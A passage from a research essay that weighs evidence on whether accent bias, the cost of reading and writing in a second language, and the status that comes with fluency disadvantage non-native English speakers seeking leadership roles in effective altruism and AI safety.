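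That figure is the right comparison for the staff and leaders of technical safety groups, because it covers people who live in the United States and write their papers in English. A large shortfall of non-native speakers among safety leaders would be hard to explain by a lack of non-native speakers who are good at AI research. It might still have causes other than language, including visas, security rules and differences in who takes an interest in AI safety. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for safety organisations, so the size of any shortfall is unknown.

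### What is known about the leaders

The closest thing to a census of the field is a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that 18% of them, or about 22 people, were leading or helping to lead an organisation. The published results cover age, gender, politics, personality and moral values, but not country or language. Almost all respondents came through LessWrong, an English-language forum, so the sample probably missed many non-native speakers.

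Some respondents worried that the field rewards good communicators over people who make research progress. Berg and colleagues had a language model summarise these comments, and their report doesn't give the number of people who made this one. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, an essay on the effective altruism forum, connects the same worry to language, arguing that readers can mistake a non-native speaker's unfamiliar phrasing for imprecise thinking. This is plausible, but the essay bases it on experience and offers no measurements.

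Examples of well-known leaders who grew up speaking another language are poor evidence against the overrepresentation of native speakers. They show that non-native speakers can reach the top, which hardly anyone disputes. If each of the 115 organisations on the field-size list had one director, and 85% of the directors were native speakers, there would still be about 17 non-native speakers to name.

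Pham challenged readers to count how many leading non-native speakers they could think of. This method has the opposite weakness, because people most easily remember leaders who give talks and podcast interviews in English, and those may be the most fluent. A proper test would start from a complete list of directors and ask each of them whether they are a native English speaker.

### Technical jobs and persuasive ones

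If language does matter, it should matter less for researchers, who can show that an experiment works by sharing the code, than for policy advisers, grantmakers and heads of communications, who depend much more on conversation and writing. Pham's argument therefore implies that non-native speakers will be more common among technical leaders than among leaders in policy and funding.

The data needed to check this is missing at each step. MATS does report its tracks separately, and 107 of the 1,683 people who chose the empirical track received offers, compared with 17 of the 445 who chose policy and strategy. However, some people chose more than one track, and the difference in success rates can't show whether language mattered. The AI-text detector also flagged more answers on the policy and governance questions (42% to 51%) than on the empirical ones (33% to 38%). That might mean that applicants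 with weaker English used AI for the harder writing, or only that those questions were easier to answer with a chatbot.

Some policy work is also done outside English-speaking capitals. The largest employer in the non-technical half of the field-size list is the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, with an estimated 50 people. Most of its staff are probably non-native English speakers, because the Commission recruits mainly from EU countries. A Polish official there may spend much of the day working in English with colleagues who also learned it at school, and would be in a very different position from a Polish candidate for a job at a Washington think tank.

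## How does an accent change the way candidates are judged?

Psychologists and economists have run dozens of hiring experiments in which listeners judge the same answers spoken in different accents. On average, listeners are less willing to hire a candidate with a foreign accent than one with a standard accent. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with grantmakers or mentors in effective altruism or AI safety, so applying the results to those jobs takes some guesswork.

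### A typical experiment

Roessel, Schoel and colleagues (2019), in *Shedding New Light on the Evaluation of Accented Speakers*, asked 137 students at a German university to judge a candidate for an assistant professorship. Each student heard one recording of just under a minute, in which a woman explained in English why she would be a good lecturer. The speaker was either an American or a German with a strong or very slight German accent. Two German women each recorded both accents, so differences between their voices could not explain any difference in how students judged the two accents.

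The researchers also varied what the candidate said. In half of the recordings she gave good reasons to hire her, such as clearly structured seminars, and in the other half she gave poor ones, such as having always wanted to be a professor. Students who heard a German candidate also learned that she would teach in German, so her English was irrelevant to the job.

When the reasons were good, students rated the German with a strong accent well below the American and the German with a slight accent, whom they rated about equally. Good reasons raised the ratings of those two but made no detectable difference for the German with a strong accent. Only about 23 students heard each version, so this last finding may not replicate. The penalty for a strong accent is better established, because it appeared again in two further experiments with 139 students each.

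In one of those, the researchers warned half of the students that accents bias people's judgement and asked them not to rely on feelings or stereotypes. Among the students who were warned, the gap between the strong and slight accents was no longer statistically significant, but the evidence that the warning itself narrowed the gap was borderline (p = 0.06).

### How big is the penalty?

Researchers use a measure called d to compare experiments that have different rating scales. It is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. Suppose listeners rate candidates with a standard accent 5.0 out of 7 on average and other candidates 4.3, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference is 0.7, so d is about 0.47. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen candidate with a standard accent would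 be rated higher than a randomly chosen candidate from the other group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal.

Three recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found biases of almost the same size in favour of standard accents. One, *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024), combined 139 effects from 27 studies with 4,576 participants and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations (d = 0.47). Another, *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025), found a difference of 0.46 across 41 effects and 7,596 participants. The gap was about the same in the more rigorous studies it reviewed as in the less rigorous ones.

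Schulte, Basch and colleagues (2024), in *Do ethnic, migration-based, and regional language varieties put applicants at a disadvantage?*, pooled 22 studies with a total of 3,615 raters. Some of the studies were on regional dialects. Raters scored speakers of non-standard varieties 0.51 standard deviations lower on whether they should be hired and 0.70 lower on competence, but only 0.17 lower on warmth. Schulte and colleagues concluded that any tendency to publish only studies that found a penalty had little effect on the results.

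The three teams searched much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Still, the penalty appears in several countries and with many accents, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Many raters in these studies are students or people recruited online. However, Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024), which summarises work by Schulte and colleagues, reports no evidence that human resources managers are less susceptible to accent bias than other raters.

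### What happens when few people are chosen

A gap of 0.46 standard deviations matters more when selection is tougher. Suppose interviewers rate two equally able groups of applicants, one with a standard accent and one without. Each group's ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the second group's average is 0.46 standard deviations lower.

A bar that 10% of the first group passes would be 1.28 standard deviations above that group's average and 1.74 above the second group's, so only about 4% of the second group would pass. If each group had 1,000 applicants, 100 people with a standard accent and about 41 without one would be selected. The first group would make up half of the applicants but 71% of those selected. The imbalance would be much milder with an easier bar. If half of the first group passed, 32% of the second group would too.

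A penalty of this size could therefore produce an imbalance like the one Michel found among funders' staff, 70% of whom seemed to be native English speakers, though the resemblance is not evidence that it did. The example assumes that half of the applicants are native speakers, that every non-native speaker has the kind of accent used in the experiments, and that one rating decides the outcome. But some non-native speakers have a standard accent, and most organisations consider more than one interview.

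### Prejudice or effort?

*Hear, hear! A review of accent discrimination at work* (Hideg, Shen and Koval, 2024) describes two main explanations for the penalty. The first is stereotyping. The accent marks a speaker as an outsider, and listeners apply their beliefs about outsiders, such as that they are less competent. The second is processing fluency, which is how easily a listener takes in speech, regardless of its content. Unfamiliar pronunciation takes more effort to follow, and the listener may hold that effort against the speaker or assume that colleagues and customers will be unwilling to make it.

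Both explanations predict a gap, so researchers look at what makes it larger or smaller. If effort is the cause, speakers who are harder to understand should face a larger penalty, but neither Spence and colleagues nor Maindidze and colleagues found that. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Spence writes that the penalty grew with the difference in perceived status, which includes competence and intelligence. Maindidze and colleagues found that seeing accented candidates as less competent strongly predicted the penalty. Both results favour stereotyping, though perhaps not by much, since judging whether someone is competent is nearly the same as judging whether to hire them.

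Spence and colleagues found a larger accent penalty in jobs that need a lot of communication, such as customer service, but Maindidze and colleagues found that a job's speaking requirements made no significant difference. The two reviews may disagree because they included different studies or classified jobs differently.

Influential jobs in effective altruism and AI safety differ greatly in how much talking they involve, so it matters whether the accent penalty depends on the job. If Spence and colleagues are right, an accent should count against a candidate more in grantmaking, policy or fundraising than in technical research. An engineer would be penalised as much at interview as a fundraiser if Maindidze and colleagues are right. That would be hard to defend as a judgement about the engineer's work, whether or not fluent speech is a reasonable requirement for fundraising.

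A larger accent penalty in jobs that involve a lot of talking wouldn't prove that interviewers were thinking only about communication. Spence points out that people rarely want to look prejudiced, and "hard to understand" is a more respectable reason for rejecting someone than "foreign". That reason is easier to give when the job involves talking.

A newer experiment found a bigger role for processing fluency, or how easily listeners understand a speaker. Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026), in *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*, played job answers averaging 41 seconds to 192 residents of Calgary. The speakers were four native English-speaking men and four native Spanish-speaking men, all using the same scripts. When rating whether they would hire each speaker, listeners scored the Spanish speakers about 7 points lower out of 100. For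 every 10 points harder a listener found a speaker to understand, the hiring score fell by about 4 points. Once the researchers accounted for this, accent strength no longer predicted the hiring score.

This can be reconciled with the meta-analyses, which mostly compare averages from whole studies. Those averages could hide a link that appears when researchers follow each listener's own reactions. But in the new study, the same listener gave both ratings within a few minutes, so someone who simply disliked a speaker may have marked him down on both. Listeners also rated how hard he was to understand just before deciding whether to hire him, which may have prompted them to consider it in their decision.

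Teló and colleagues also asked listeners about their beliefs. Those who thought that an accent reveals what a person is like, and that speakers could get rid of it if they tried, marked speakers down somewhat more for being hard to understand. The effect was small, adding about 1% to the variation that the researchers could explain. It suggests that the two causes can work together, with a listener first noticing the effort of understanding and then blaming the speaker for it.

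Being hard to follow can hurt candidates even without an accent. *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* reports two experiments in which participants rated candidates as less hirable when the sound and picture were poor. The effect (d = 0.44) was almost exactly the size of the accent penalty. It persisted in the second experiment even though the researchers had explicitly warned participants about the bias. An applicant who interviews from Nairobi over a bad connection might be rated lower for reasons unrelated to their English.

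Both causes probably contribute, but the evidence doesn't show clearly how much each one does. The effort of understanding an accent should fade as an interviewer gets used to the candidate's voice, whereas a stereotype might not.

### Who loses most?

The effect of an accent differs greatly between female and male candidates. In the studies that Spence and colleagues pooled, women with non-standard accents did worse than women with standard ones, while men did equally well with either. Maindidze and colleagues also found a larger penalty for women, particularly when most of the raters were women. In the experiment *Assessing language-based discrimination in Australia*, 153 listeners rated clips of speakers from five backgrounds. Background made no difference for the men, according to ANU Reporter's *Double disadvantage*, but listeners rated Anglo women the most employable and Russian-speaking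 women the least.

An accent can count against men too. All the speakers in the Calgary experiment were men, and those with Spanish accents received lower ratings. For women, an accent is sometimes an advantage. Hideg and colleagues describe a Canadian experiment in which participants saw women with a Mandarin accent as warmer than women with a Canadian one, and rated them as more hirable in industries that people think of as feminine, but not in masculine ones. The researchers suspected that this pushes immigrant women towards lower-status work.

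The origin of the accent matters too. Spence and colleagues found a strong penalty for foreign accents, such as Chinese compared with American, but none between regional accents such as American and British. Hosoda and Stone-Romero (2010), in *The effects of foreign accents on employment-related decisions*, found that raters viewed applicants with French accents at least as favourably as applicants with American ones. The applicants' names changed along with their accents, so the names may explain part of that result.

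"Non-native speaker" is therefore a rough guide to who is at risk. A French grantmaker and a Chinese one both learned English as a second language, but people in San Francisco may respond quite differently to their accents. The studies also generally classify an Indian accent as non-standard, so native speakers from Delhi may be at risk as well.

Nguyen and Wellman (2024), in *Prototypically American*, showed 375 white American adults a job advertisement for a manager, a résumé and a photograph of a white, Black or Asian man, and played a recording in either a standard or a foreign accent. Participants were less inclined to hire the men with foreign accents, but accent explained only about 2% of the variation in their recommendations and made no difference to the salary they proposed.

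The effect of a foreign accent on hiring recommendations did not differ significantly by race. But participants felt less warmly towards the Black candidate when he had a foreign accent, which was not true of the other two candidates. Each foreign accent (Eastern European, West African and East Asian) came from a single speaker, so the differences could partly reflect those three men's voices.

Sultana, Pekerti and colleagues (2023) surveyed immigrant and Australian-born managers in Australia, and found that race and accent explained most of the career barriers the managers perceived, while being an immigrant mattered much less. According to Hideg and colleagues' summary, non-white immigrants with foreign accents reported the most difficulty in getting mentoring, support and promotion. Non-white immigrants with Australian accents reported less difficulty than that group, and white immigrants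 with foreign accents reported some. White immigrants with Australian accents reported the least, and were closest to white managers born in Australia.

This is the closest the literature comes to Pham's worry that small losses add up over a career. But it relies on managers' perceptions, and accent was not assigned at random. People who sound Australian have often lived in Australia since childhood, so they also have school friends, local degrees and years of contacts there. The survey can't separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of accent.

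### Non-native listeners do it too

Non-native speakers can also penalise the accent of their own country, so putting more of them on hiring panels may not remove the penalty. Most of the students who marked down strong German accents in the experiments by Roessel and colleagues were German. In *To hire or not to hire*, Kuyucu, Erden and colleagues (2026) asked 391 Turkish-speaking university students to assess candidates for tutoring jobs. The students rated speakers with a standard American accent as more competent than speakers with a Turkish accent, and preferred them as tutors in both English and maths.

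It is easy to understand why people would prefer an English tutor with an American accent, since pronunciation is part of what the tutor teaches. The preference makes much less sense for a maths tutor, especially among people who share the accent they rate lower. Schulte and colleagues likewise found across studies that candidates with non-standard accents did no better when the raters spoke a non-standard variety themselves.

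Mixed panels may have other benefits. A Turkish grantmaker may know which universities in Ankara are good, or ask questions that an American would not think of. But there is little reason to expect that replacing half of EA Funds' native speakers with non-native ones would be enough to remove the accent penalty.

### Do listeners believe accented speakers less?

Interviewers have to judge, among other things, whether to believe what a candidate says. Grantmakers do the same when an applicant describes a plan they cannot fully check. A 2010 experiment by Lev-Ari and Keysar suggested that accent affects belief directly. Native English speakers heard 45 obscure claims, such as "Ants don't sleep", and rated how true each one seemed. They rated claims as less true when the speaker had a foreign accent, even though the researchers had told them that the speakers were only reciting statements written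 by a native speaker.

Lev-Ari and Keysar thought listeners mistook the difficulty of understanding a sentence for a sign that it was false. They argued that prejudice could not be why listeners doubted the speakers, who were only passing on someone else's statements.

*Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) describes mixed results from later studies. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari replicated the effect and found that it shrank after listeners had heard the same accent for a while. Two other teams confirmed it only in part. Souza and Markman found no effect when they reused the original statements with Brazilian and Korean speakers, and Stocker found none with several accents in Switzerland.

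Lorenzoni and colleagues then ran their own test with 60 Italians. Half heard claims from 20 native speakers, and half heard the same claims from 20 strongly accented foreigners from 16 countries. On a scale from 1 to 6, claims that listeners had not heard before received an average rating of 3.58 with native speakers and 3.50 with foreign ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. With only 30 people in each group, the test could have missed a small effect. An accent seems to lower belief sometimes but often doesn't, and the original finding is too unreliable to count for much.

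A second group of Italians rated the speakers and judged the foreigners less competent, less successful and less honest. Those impressions had no visible effect on how true the first group thought the claims were, so listeners can apparently think less of a speaker without disbelieving what the speaker says. Employers judge the speaker when they hire, so the failed replications are only mildly reassuring for job candidates.

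### From one-minute recordings to real jobs

There are good reasons to expect a smaller accent penalty when a mentor at MATS assesses candidates than in most of these experiments, where the listener heard a stranger for about a minute and lost nothing by choosing badly. A mentor may also have an application, a work test and references to go on, and a strong record leaves less room for first impressions. Listeners also adapt quickly. Lorenzoni and colleagues cite research in which less than a minute of exposure overcame the initial delay in processing a foreign accent, and an interviewer who works in Berkeley or London has probably heard many accents already.

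The penalty also appears outside the laboratory. *Foreign Accents in the Early Hiring Process* (Schmaus and Kristen, 2022) describes a field experiment in Germany in which callers asked employers whether an advertised job was still open. A Turkish name alone did not reduce the share of positive replies, but a Turkish accent did, and employers told callers with the accent more often that the job had been filled. The difference did not seem to come from trouble understanding them. This is strong evidence that accent can matter in real hiring, but the experiment covered only the first contact with an employer. Turkish immigrants also face particular prejudice in Germany, so a Dutch applicant to a London charity, for example, may face little penalty.

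The best evidence on work tests comes from Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues (2025), in *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs*. They had people in the United States take 15-question maths and verbal tests and record a short script about their tastes, such as in coffee and ice cream. Another 1,472 people played employers, with money at stake. They saw a brief profile of a worker, heard the recording, guessed the worker's score and decided how much to pay for it. The researchers used AI to give all workers of the same sex the same voice, in one version with the worker's own accent and in the other with a neutral American one.

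Employers who heard the accents expected accented workers to score 0.33 points lower in maths and 0.66 points lower on the verbal test than other workers. These guesses did not match the real differences in scores. Employers also offered accented workers 3.5% less for maths and 7.9% less for verbal skills. In a second experiment, for some of their evaluations, employers received information about how the worker had done on the test. The pay gap for maths disappeared, but the gap for verbal skills remained, at 16%.

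Taveras and colleagues studied ordinary people and used small sums, so the percentages won't carry over to a hiring round at a funder, but the contrast between the two skills might. A good coding test score may protect an accented applicant for a technical research job more than a good writing test score protects one for a policy or grantmaking job, because interviewers still treat the accent as evidence about verbal ability.

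How much a work test helps also depends on how an organisation combines it with the interviews. We can extend the earlier example by assuming that any two scores correlate at 0.5, the organisation averages all the scores, and each interviewer has the full bias of 0.46.

| What decides | Pass rate, standard accent | Pass rate, other accents |
|---|---|---|
| One interview | 10% | 4% |
| Two interviews | 10% | 3.5% |
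| One interview and a work test marked without hearing the applicant | 10% | 6% |

The work test reduces the gap, since accent cannot affect that half of the score. The second interview widens it slightly. Averaging two interviewers' scores cancels some of their random errors, but if both have the same bias, it remains and makes up more of the error that is left. The second interviewer may have more time to get used to the applicant's voice, so the bias might be smaller. Extra interviews alone would not fix the problem.

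Experiments of this kind also leave out the demands of live conversation, which could make real interviews harder for non-native speakers. The speakers usually read from a script, so their grammar and vocabulary are as good as anyone's. A real candidate has to follow fast questions, find words in a second language and notice when the interviewer has misunderstood. Someone with a barely noticeable accent may still find all of that difficult.

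## What does it cost a researcher to work in a second language?

Surveys of scientists and philosophers suggest that non-native English speakers take longer to read papers and prepare talks, and that many of them keep quiet in discussions or skip events. Even those with excellent English report some difficulty, though less. Nobody seems to have measured these problems among people who work in effective altruism or AI safety.

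### Environmental scientists in eight countries

*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 researchers in ecology, conservation and related fields, all of whom had published at least one paper in English as first author. They came from eight countries, which the team chose to help separate the effects of language from those of wealth. Japan, for example, is rich but has low average English proficiency, while Nigeria is much poorer but has English as an official language.

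Respondents reported how long they had spent on the last English paper they read, the last one they wrote and the last talk they gave in English. The team compared native English speakers with people from countries where average English proficiency is moderate (Spain, Bolivia and Ukraine) or low (Japan, Nepal and Bangladesh).

| | Native English speakers | Moderate-proficiency countries | Low-proficiency countries |
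|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to write a first draft | – | 51% | 30% |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | – | 94% | 38% |
| Had a paper rejected because of its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Often or always asked to improve their English when revising | 3% | 43% | 43% |

The figures for reading, writing and rejection are for researchers who had published only one paper in English. More experienced non-native speakers wrote as fast as native speakers, and the gap in reading time narrowed with experience. The gap in preparing talks was about the same at every career stage.

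Researchers from countries with low average English proficiency needed less extra time for writing and talks than those from countries with moderate proficiency, so a country's average English doesn't fully explain the difficulties its researchers face. One likely reason is that the average is a poor guide to its scientists' English. Amano and colleagues suspect that in poorer countries, mainly people who could afford an education in English become researchers.

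About 30% of the early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always decided against attending English-language conferences because of the language barrier, and about half often or always avoided giving talks. People who stay away from conferences also miss the chance to meet future colleagues, employers and funders.

### Philosophers

The survey by Peters and colleagues is more useful here, partly because they asked each person about their own English. They preregistered their analysis plan and ran the survey in seven languages in late 2024. The final sample had 298 native English speakers and 1,317 non-native speakers, living in 68 countries.

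The non-native speakers had published 35.1% fewer philosophy articles in English than native speakers, after adjustment for academic position, region and how much their native language mattered to their career. Among those who rated their English at the two highest levels of the standard European scale (C1 and C2), the gap was still 27%. They were not necessarily less productive, because they may also have published in languages such as Japanese or Spanish, which an employer in London may be unable to read.

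Non-native speakers took an average of 2.02 hours to read and understand a 10- to 15-page article, compared with 1.51 hours for native speakers. They also spent longer preparing a talk (8.0 hours compared with 6.7), though that difference could be due to chance. Those at the two highest levels of English proficiency prepared talks about as quickly as native speakers, while those at lower levels needed up to 94% more time.

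The largest differences were in who took part in discussions. Among non-native speakers, 65% had avoided asking a question at a philosophy event because they lacked confidence in their English, compared with 16% of native speakers. About 35% had avoided an event for that reason, compared with 5% of native speakers. Even among non-native speakers at the two highest levels of English, about 60% had avoided asking a question and 25% had avoided an event. Half of this group had felt ridiculed or taken less seriously because of their English, as had 29% of native speakers.

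Non-native speakers in the survey reported taking 4.8 months on average to write a first draft and native speakers 5.2, which isn't a significant difference. Peters and colleagues suggest that non-native speakers may stop at a rougher draft and leave the polishing to colleagues, proofreaders or AI tools, while native speakers polish as they write. The people who found writing in English hardest may also have already left philosophy. The result therefore doesn't rule out an extra burden on non-native speakers. One respondent reported paying up to €400 to have a single paper proofread, with no guarantee that a journal would accept it.

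### Why philosophy is the closer comparison

Ecologists can present much of their case in graphs, equations and data, which look much the same in any language. Philosophers argue mainly in prose, where a small change in wording can change the argument. They also can't settle most disagreements by experiment, so they depend on other people to find mistakes in their arguments.

Much of the work in effective altruism, such as a forum post on the moral importance of future generations or a memo on whether to fund a new charity, has to persuade readers through reasoning that they can only partly check. If non-native speakers hold back their questions and objections, the group loses criticism it needs, and senior people have fewer chances to notice these speakers. Technical AI safety research is closer to the natural sciences and depends less on this kind of persuasion.

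The comparison is imperfect because grantmakers, unlike academics, usually don't need to publish. Also, about 40% of the philosophers were students, who may be more nervous about speaking up than people who run organisations.

### How 22 minutes add up

Non-native English-speaking philosophers at the two highest proficiency levels took about 22 minutes longer than native speakers to read an article. At that rate, a researcher who read five articles of this length a week for 46 weeks a year would spend about 84 extra hours reading, or 12 seven-hour working days.

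| English level | Hours per article | Extra hours a week | Extra working days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 1.49 | – | – |
| C1 or C2 | 1.85 | 1.8 | 12 |
| B2 (upper intermediate) | 2.73 | 6.2 | 41 |
| B1 or below | 3.17 | 8.4 | 55 |

Most non-native speakers who compete for influential jobs probably have C1 or C2 English. Twelve extra days of reading a year add up to about half a working year over a decade. A researcher who can't spare that time will read only four articles for every five that a native speaker reads.

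The estimate is uncertain because the survey's margin of error for this group runs from almost no extra reading time to about 50% more, or about 26 days a year. The example also assumes that the gap never closes, although the environmental scientists' answers suggest that it narrows with experience. On the other hand, Amano and colleagues calculated a larger loss for beginners from countries with low English proficiency, who would lose 19 working days a year if they read 200 papers and spent 40 extra minutes on each.

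Losing twelve days a year wouldn't stop a strong researcher from becoming a director, but it adds to the time spent on talks and language corrections. The lost time probably does the most harm early on, when fellowships and first jobs determine who stays in the field. Two people of equal ability who work equally hard could reach the age of thirty with different records, because one of them has read less, published less in English and met fewer people at conferences. An employer would reasonably prefer the stronger record, without any prejudice about language. Pham's small losses could build up in this way even if every selection panel were fair.

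### How far to trust the surveys

Respondents in both surveys estimated their own times. People remember hours of reading badly, although both teams reduced the problem by asking about the most recent paper or talk. Ordinary forgetting would make the figures noisier but wouldn't necessarily create a gap between the groups. A bigger worry is that people who believe English has held them back may remember more of the delays, or blame more of them on language.

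The respondents also volunteered, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong views on academic English may have been more likely to take part. That would exaggerate the disadvantage of working in a second language. But both surveys mostly missed people who had given up on research, and the survey of environmental scientists excluded anyone who had never published in English as first author. If language drove some of those people out, the surveys understate the disadvantage. It is hard to tell which bias is larger.

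The wording of some questions may exaggerate the gaps. Both teams asked how often people had avoided events because they weren't confident in their English. A shy native speaker who never asks questions would answer "never", because the cause is shyness, while a shy non-native speaker might blame English for the same silence. The 65% and 16% figures therefore don't show how much more often non-native speakers stay silent overall. To measure that, a survey would have to ask how many questions people had asked at their last event, without mentioning language.

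Peters and colleagues adjusted for academic position, so the gap in publications can't simply come from having more students among the non-native speakers. They also adjusted for region, which should remove some of the differences between national university systems. But the survey didn't record how prestigious respondents' universities were, and the team didn't control for whether respondents had migrated. Part of the gap could therefore reflect heavier teaching loads or poorer libraries, which would reduce a philosopher's output in any language.

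Amano and colleagues adjusted for national income and the number of papers each person had published in English. The second adjustment has a drawback, because working in a second language may itself slow down publication. A Japanese ecologist with one English paper may have spent more years in research than a British ecologist with one, and that extra experience may have made them a faster reader. Comparing the two would then understate the difference between people at the same stage of their careers.

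The reading gap is the most believable of the measured disadvantages, because it appears in both surveys and doesn't depend on respondents judging what caused it. The gap in English publications is also large, but causes other than language could explain more of it.

### Do reviewers mark down non-native prose?

*The linguistic disadvantage of scholars who write in English* (Flowerdew, 2019) describes a study by Lillis and Curry of 95 papers by education and psychology researchers in four European countries. For 58 of the papers, at least one editor or reviewer treated the language as a significant problem. However, some of these comments were probably meant to help, and a paper with poor English may have other weaknesses. To find out whether the prose itself affects reviewers' judgement, researchers have to show reviewers the same work in different wording.

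*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) tested the effect of editing on 30 papers by 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, 18 of whom were non-native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, making it clearer without changing the technical content. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, never seeing both versions of the same paper. Only six of them guessed that the experiment was about writing.

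The economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher in overall quality. On average, they put their chance of accepting an original paper for a conference at 59%, and their chance of accepting an edited one 8.4 percentage points higher. Over 20 submissions, that would mean one or two more acceptances. Editing seemed to help poorly written papers most, though the difference between those and the better-written papers could be due to chance.

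This is good evidence that reviewers reward clear writing, but it isn't a direct test of bias against non-native speakers. The editors reorganised introductions and cut unnecessary words, which would improve many native speakers' papers too. The economists spent a median of only four and a half minutes on each paper, so the effect might be smaller with careful reading, though a grantmaker with many applications may read just as quickly. Feld and colleagues mention a 1980 experiment in which experts preferred the harder-to-read versions, but it used only the conclusions of four management papers.

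*Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, 2020) came closer to testing language alone. Native Chinese speakers translated four research abstracts into Chinese and back into English. The researchers then edited the results so that the science was unchanged and the text was understandable but clearly non-standard, with unusual tenses and misplaced uses of "the".

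Scholars rated the non-standard abstracts lower for scientific quality, and the difference was just statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.048). But only 37 people finished the survey, and because of a setup mistake, half of the participants saw only standard English. Other analyses usually found a difference in the same direction, but it was often not significant. The researchers called their results inconclusive, which seems right.

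AI reviewers may behave differently from human ones. This also matters for applicants, since MATS already uses a language model to score applications. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in styles typical of native and non-native writers, then had six other models review them. Native or non-native style made only a small difference, which varied by model. Confident wording had a much stronger effect, and every confidently worded version tended to score better than the same paper in cautious wording.

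Both the native and the non-native versions were grammatically correct, so the experiment can't show how AI reviewers treat mistakes. It is also unclear whether the preference for confidence hurts non-native writers, because the native-style papers contained slightly more cautious expressions than the non-native ones.

### Is academic English anyone's first language?

Hyland (2016), in *Academic publishing and the myth of linguistic injustice*, argues that researchers have exaggerated the disadvantage. Nobody grows up speaking academic English, so native speakers also need years of study to learn it. Hyland reviewed earlier research and interviewed scholars in Hong Kong, and concluded that dividing authors into native and non-native speakers discourages non-native speakers and hides the difficulties of native speakers who are new to academic writing. Isolation and a lack of money may hold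 authors back more than language does. Hyland also points out that many non-native speakers publish successfully.

Some of the philosophers' answers support Hyland. About 38% of native speakers had been asked to improve the English in their manuscripts. Several said they struggled with academic prose because of dyslexia, or hid a regional accent. A non-native speaker with an Oxford doctorate might well find publishing easier than a native speaker from a little-known college.

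Flowerdew agrees that these other obstacles matter, but replies that native speakers start with an advantage. They arrive at university with a large vocabulary and a feel for which words go together. They already know how "may", "might" and "must" differ in strength, and only have to learn how their discipline uses them. Non-native speakers have to learn both the ordinary and academic uses, usually after spending most of their school years writing in another language.

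Non-native speakers can publish despite a disadvantage, and counting those who do doesn't show how much extra work they did or how many others gave up. According to Times Higher Education's *Linguistic bias in publishing 'should not be dismissed'*, Politzer-Ahles, Holliday and colleagues (2016), in *Is linguistic injustice a myth?*, compared using these researchers' success to dismiss the disadvantage with denying that racism is a concern in the United States because the country had a black president.

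Flowerdew has the better argument about the extra effort. The environmental scientists estimated that they would read and write faster in their own language than native English speakers do in English, which suggests that the language slows them down, not that they work slowly in general. Their estimates were guesses about a hypothetical task, but they fit the experience of almost anyone who has tried to write seriously in a second language. Hyland has a stronger case for doubting that reviewers are biased against non-native authors. Flowerdew takes no strong position on that, and later experiments have not settled it.

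Hyland's objection is also weaker outside journals, because forum posts, conference conversations and strategy meetings use English much closer to the everyday language that native speakers learned as children. One philosopher surveyed by Peters and colleagues found academic English easier than informal English, and had more trouble at coffee breaks and dinners than with papers. Another said that not sharing native speakers' popular culture was a bigger obstacle to making contacts than the language itself.

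## Does fluent English bring influence inside movements and with funders?

Fluent English seems to bring influence in multinational teams, where people give more respect to colleagues who speak the official language well. This is less certain in effective altruism, where the evidence is personal testimony and one small set of interviews in which only a few people complained about language. Research on funders comes from foreign aid and academia, and suggests that polished English helps, though mostly in combination with other advantages.

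People often reach influential positions without a formal application. For example, someone impresses a senior person over lunch at a conference, who then mentions them to a grantmaker. Nobody records these conversations, so researchers know much less about them than about job interviews.

### Who ends up leading a team?

Management researchers Felipe Guzman and Sebastian Reiche published four studies in 2024 on how fluency affects a person's standing in a multinational team. In *Language fluency*, an article for the French business school IESEG, Guzman describes an analysis of 249 teams in France at an organisation whose official language was English. Team members gave more respect and admiration to colleagues with more fluent English, even after the researchers accounted for gender and personality.

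The respected members also had more influence. They got more time to present their ideas, their teammates thought those ideas were better, and they more often became informal leaders.

The teams managed themselves and the first participants were business school students, according to *Fluent speakers of a firm's corporate language are seen as higher status* (2024), a summary from Reiche's business school, IESE. The results may therefore apply better to a volunteer-run local group than to a large funder, where job titles largely determine who makes decisions.

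Students with fluent English might also have had more experience or a better education. To rule out these explanations, Guzman and Reiche asked German-English bilinguals to imagine a new teammate from Germany and played them a voice message from the teammate. An actor recorded the same message in flawless English and in English with mistakes and mispronunciations. Listeners gave the teammate higher status when the English was flawless. The researchers got the same result in Spanish, with Spanish listeners and an actor from the United States. Fluency can therefore raise someone's status by itself, although the experiments don't separate the effects of grammar and pronunciation.

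The research mainly compared non-native speakers with one another. It suggests that a Pole with excellent English will have more influence than a Pole with average English. Native speakers probably benefit too, since they are usually the most fluent. But colleagues might admire fluency more in someone who had to work for it.

In IESE's *Why It Pays Off to Be Fluent*, Reiche reports that fluency in the official language mattered more in teams whose members mostly spoke another shared language with each other than in very international teams that used the official language all day, where people were more forgiving of mistakes. If effective altruism works the same way, fluency might matter most in a national group whose members chat in German but write to funders in English. The member with the best English could become the group's spokesperson, and then the only member foreign grantmakers know.

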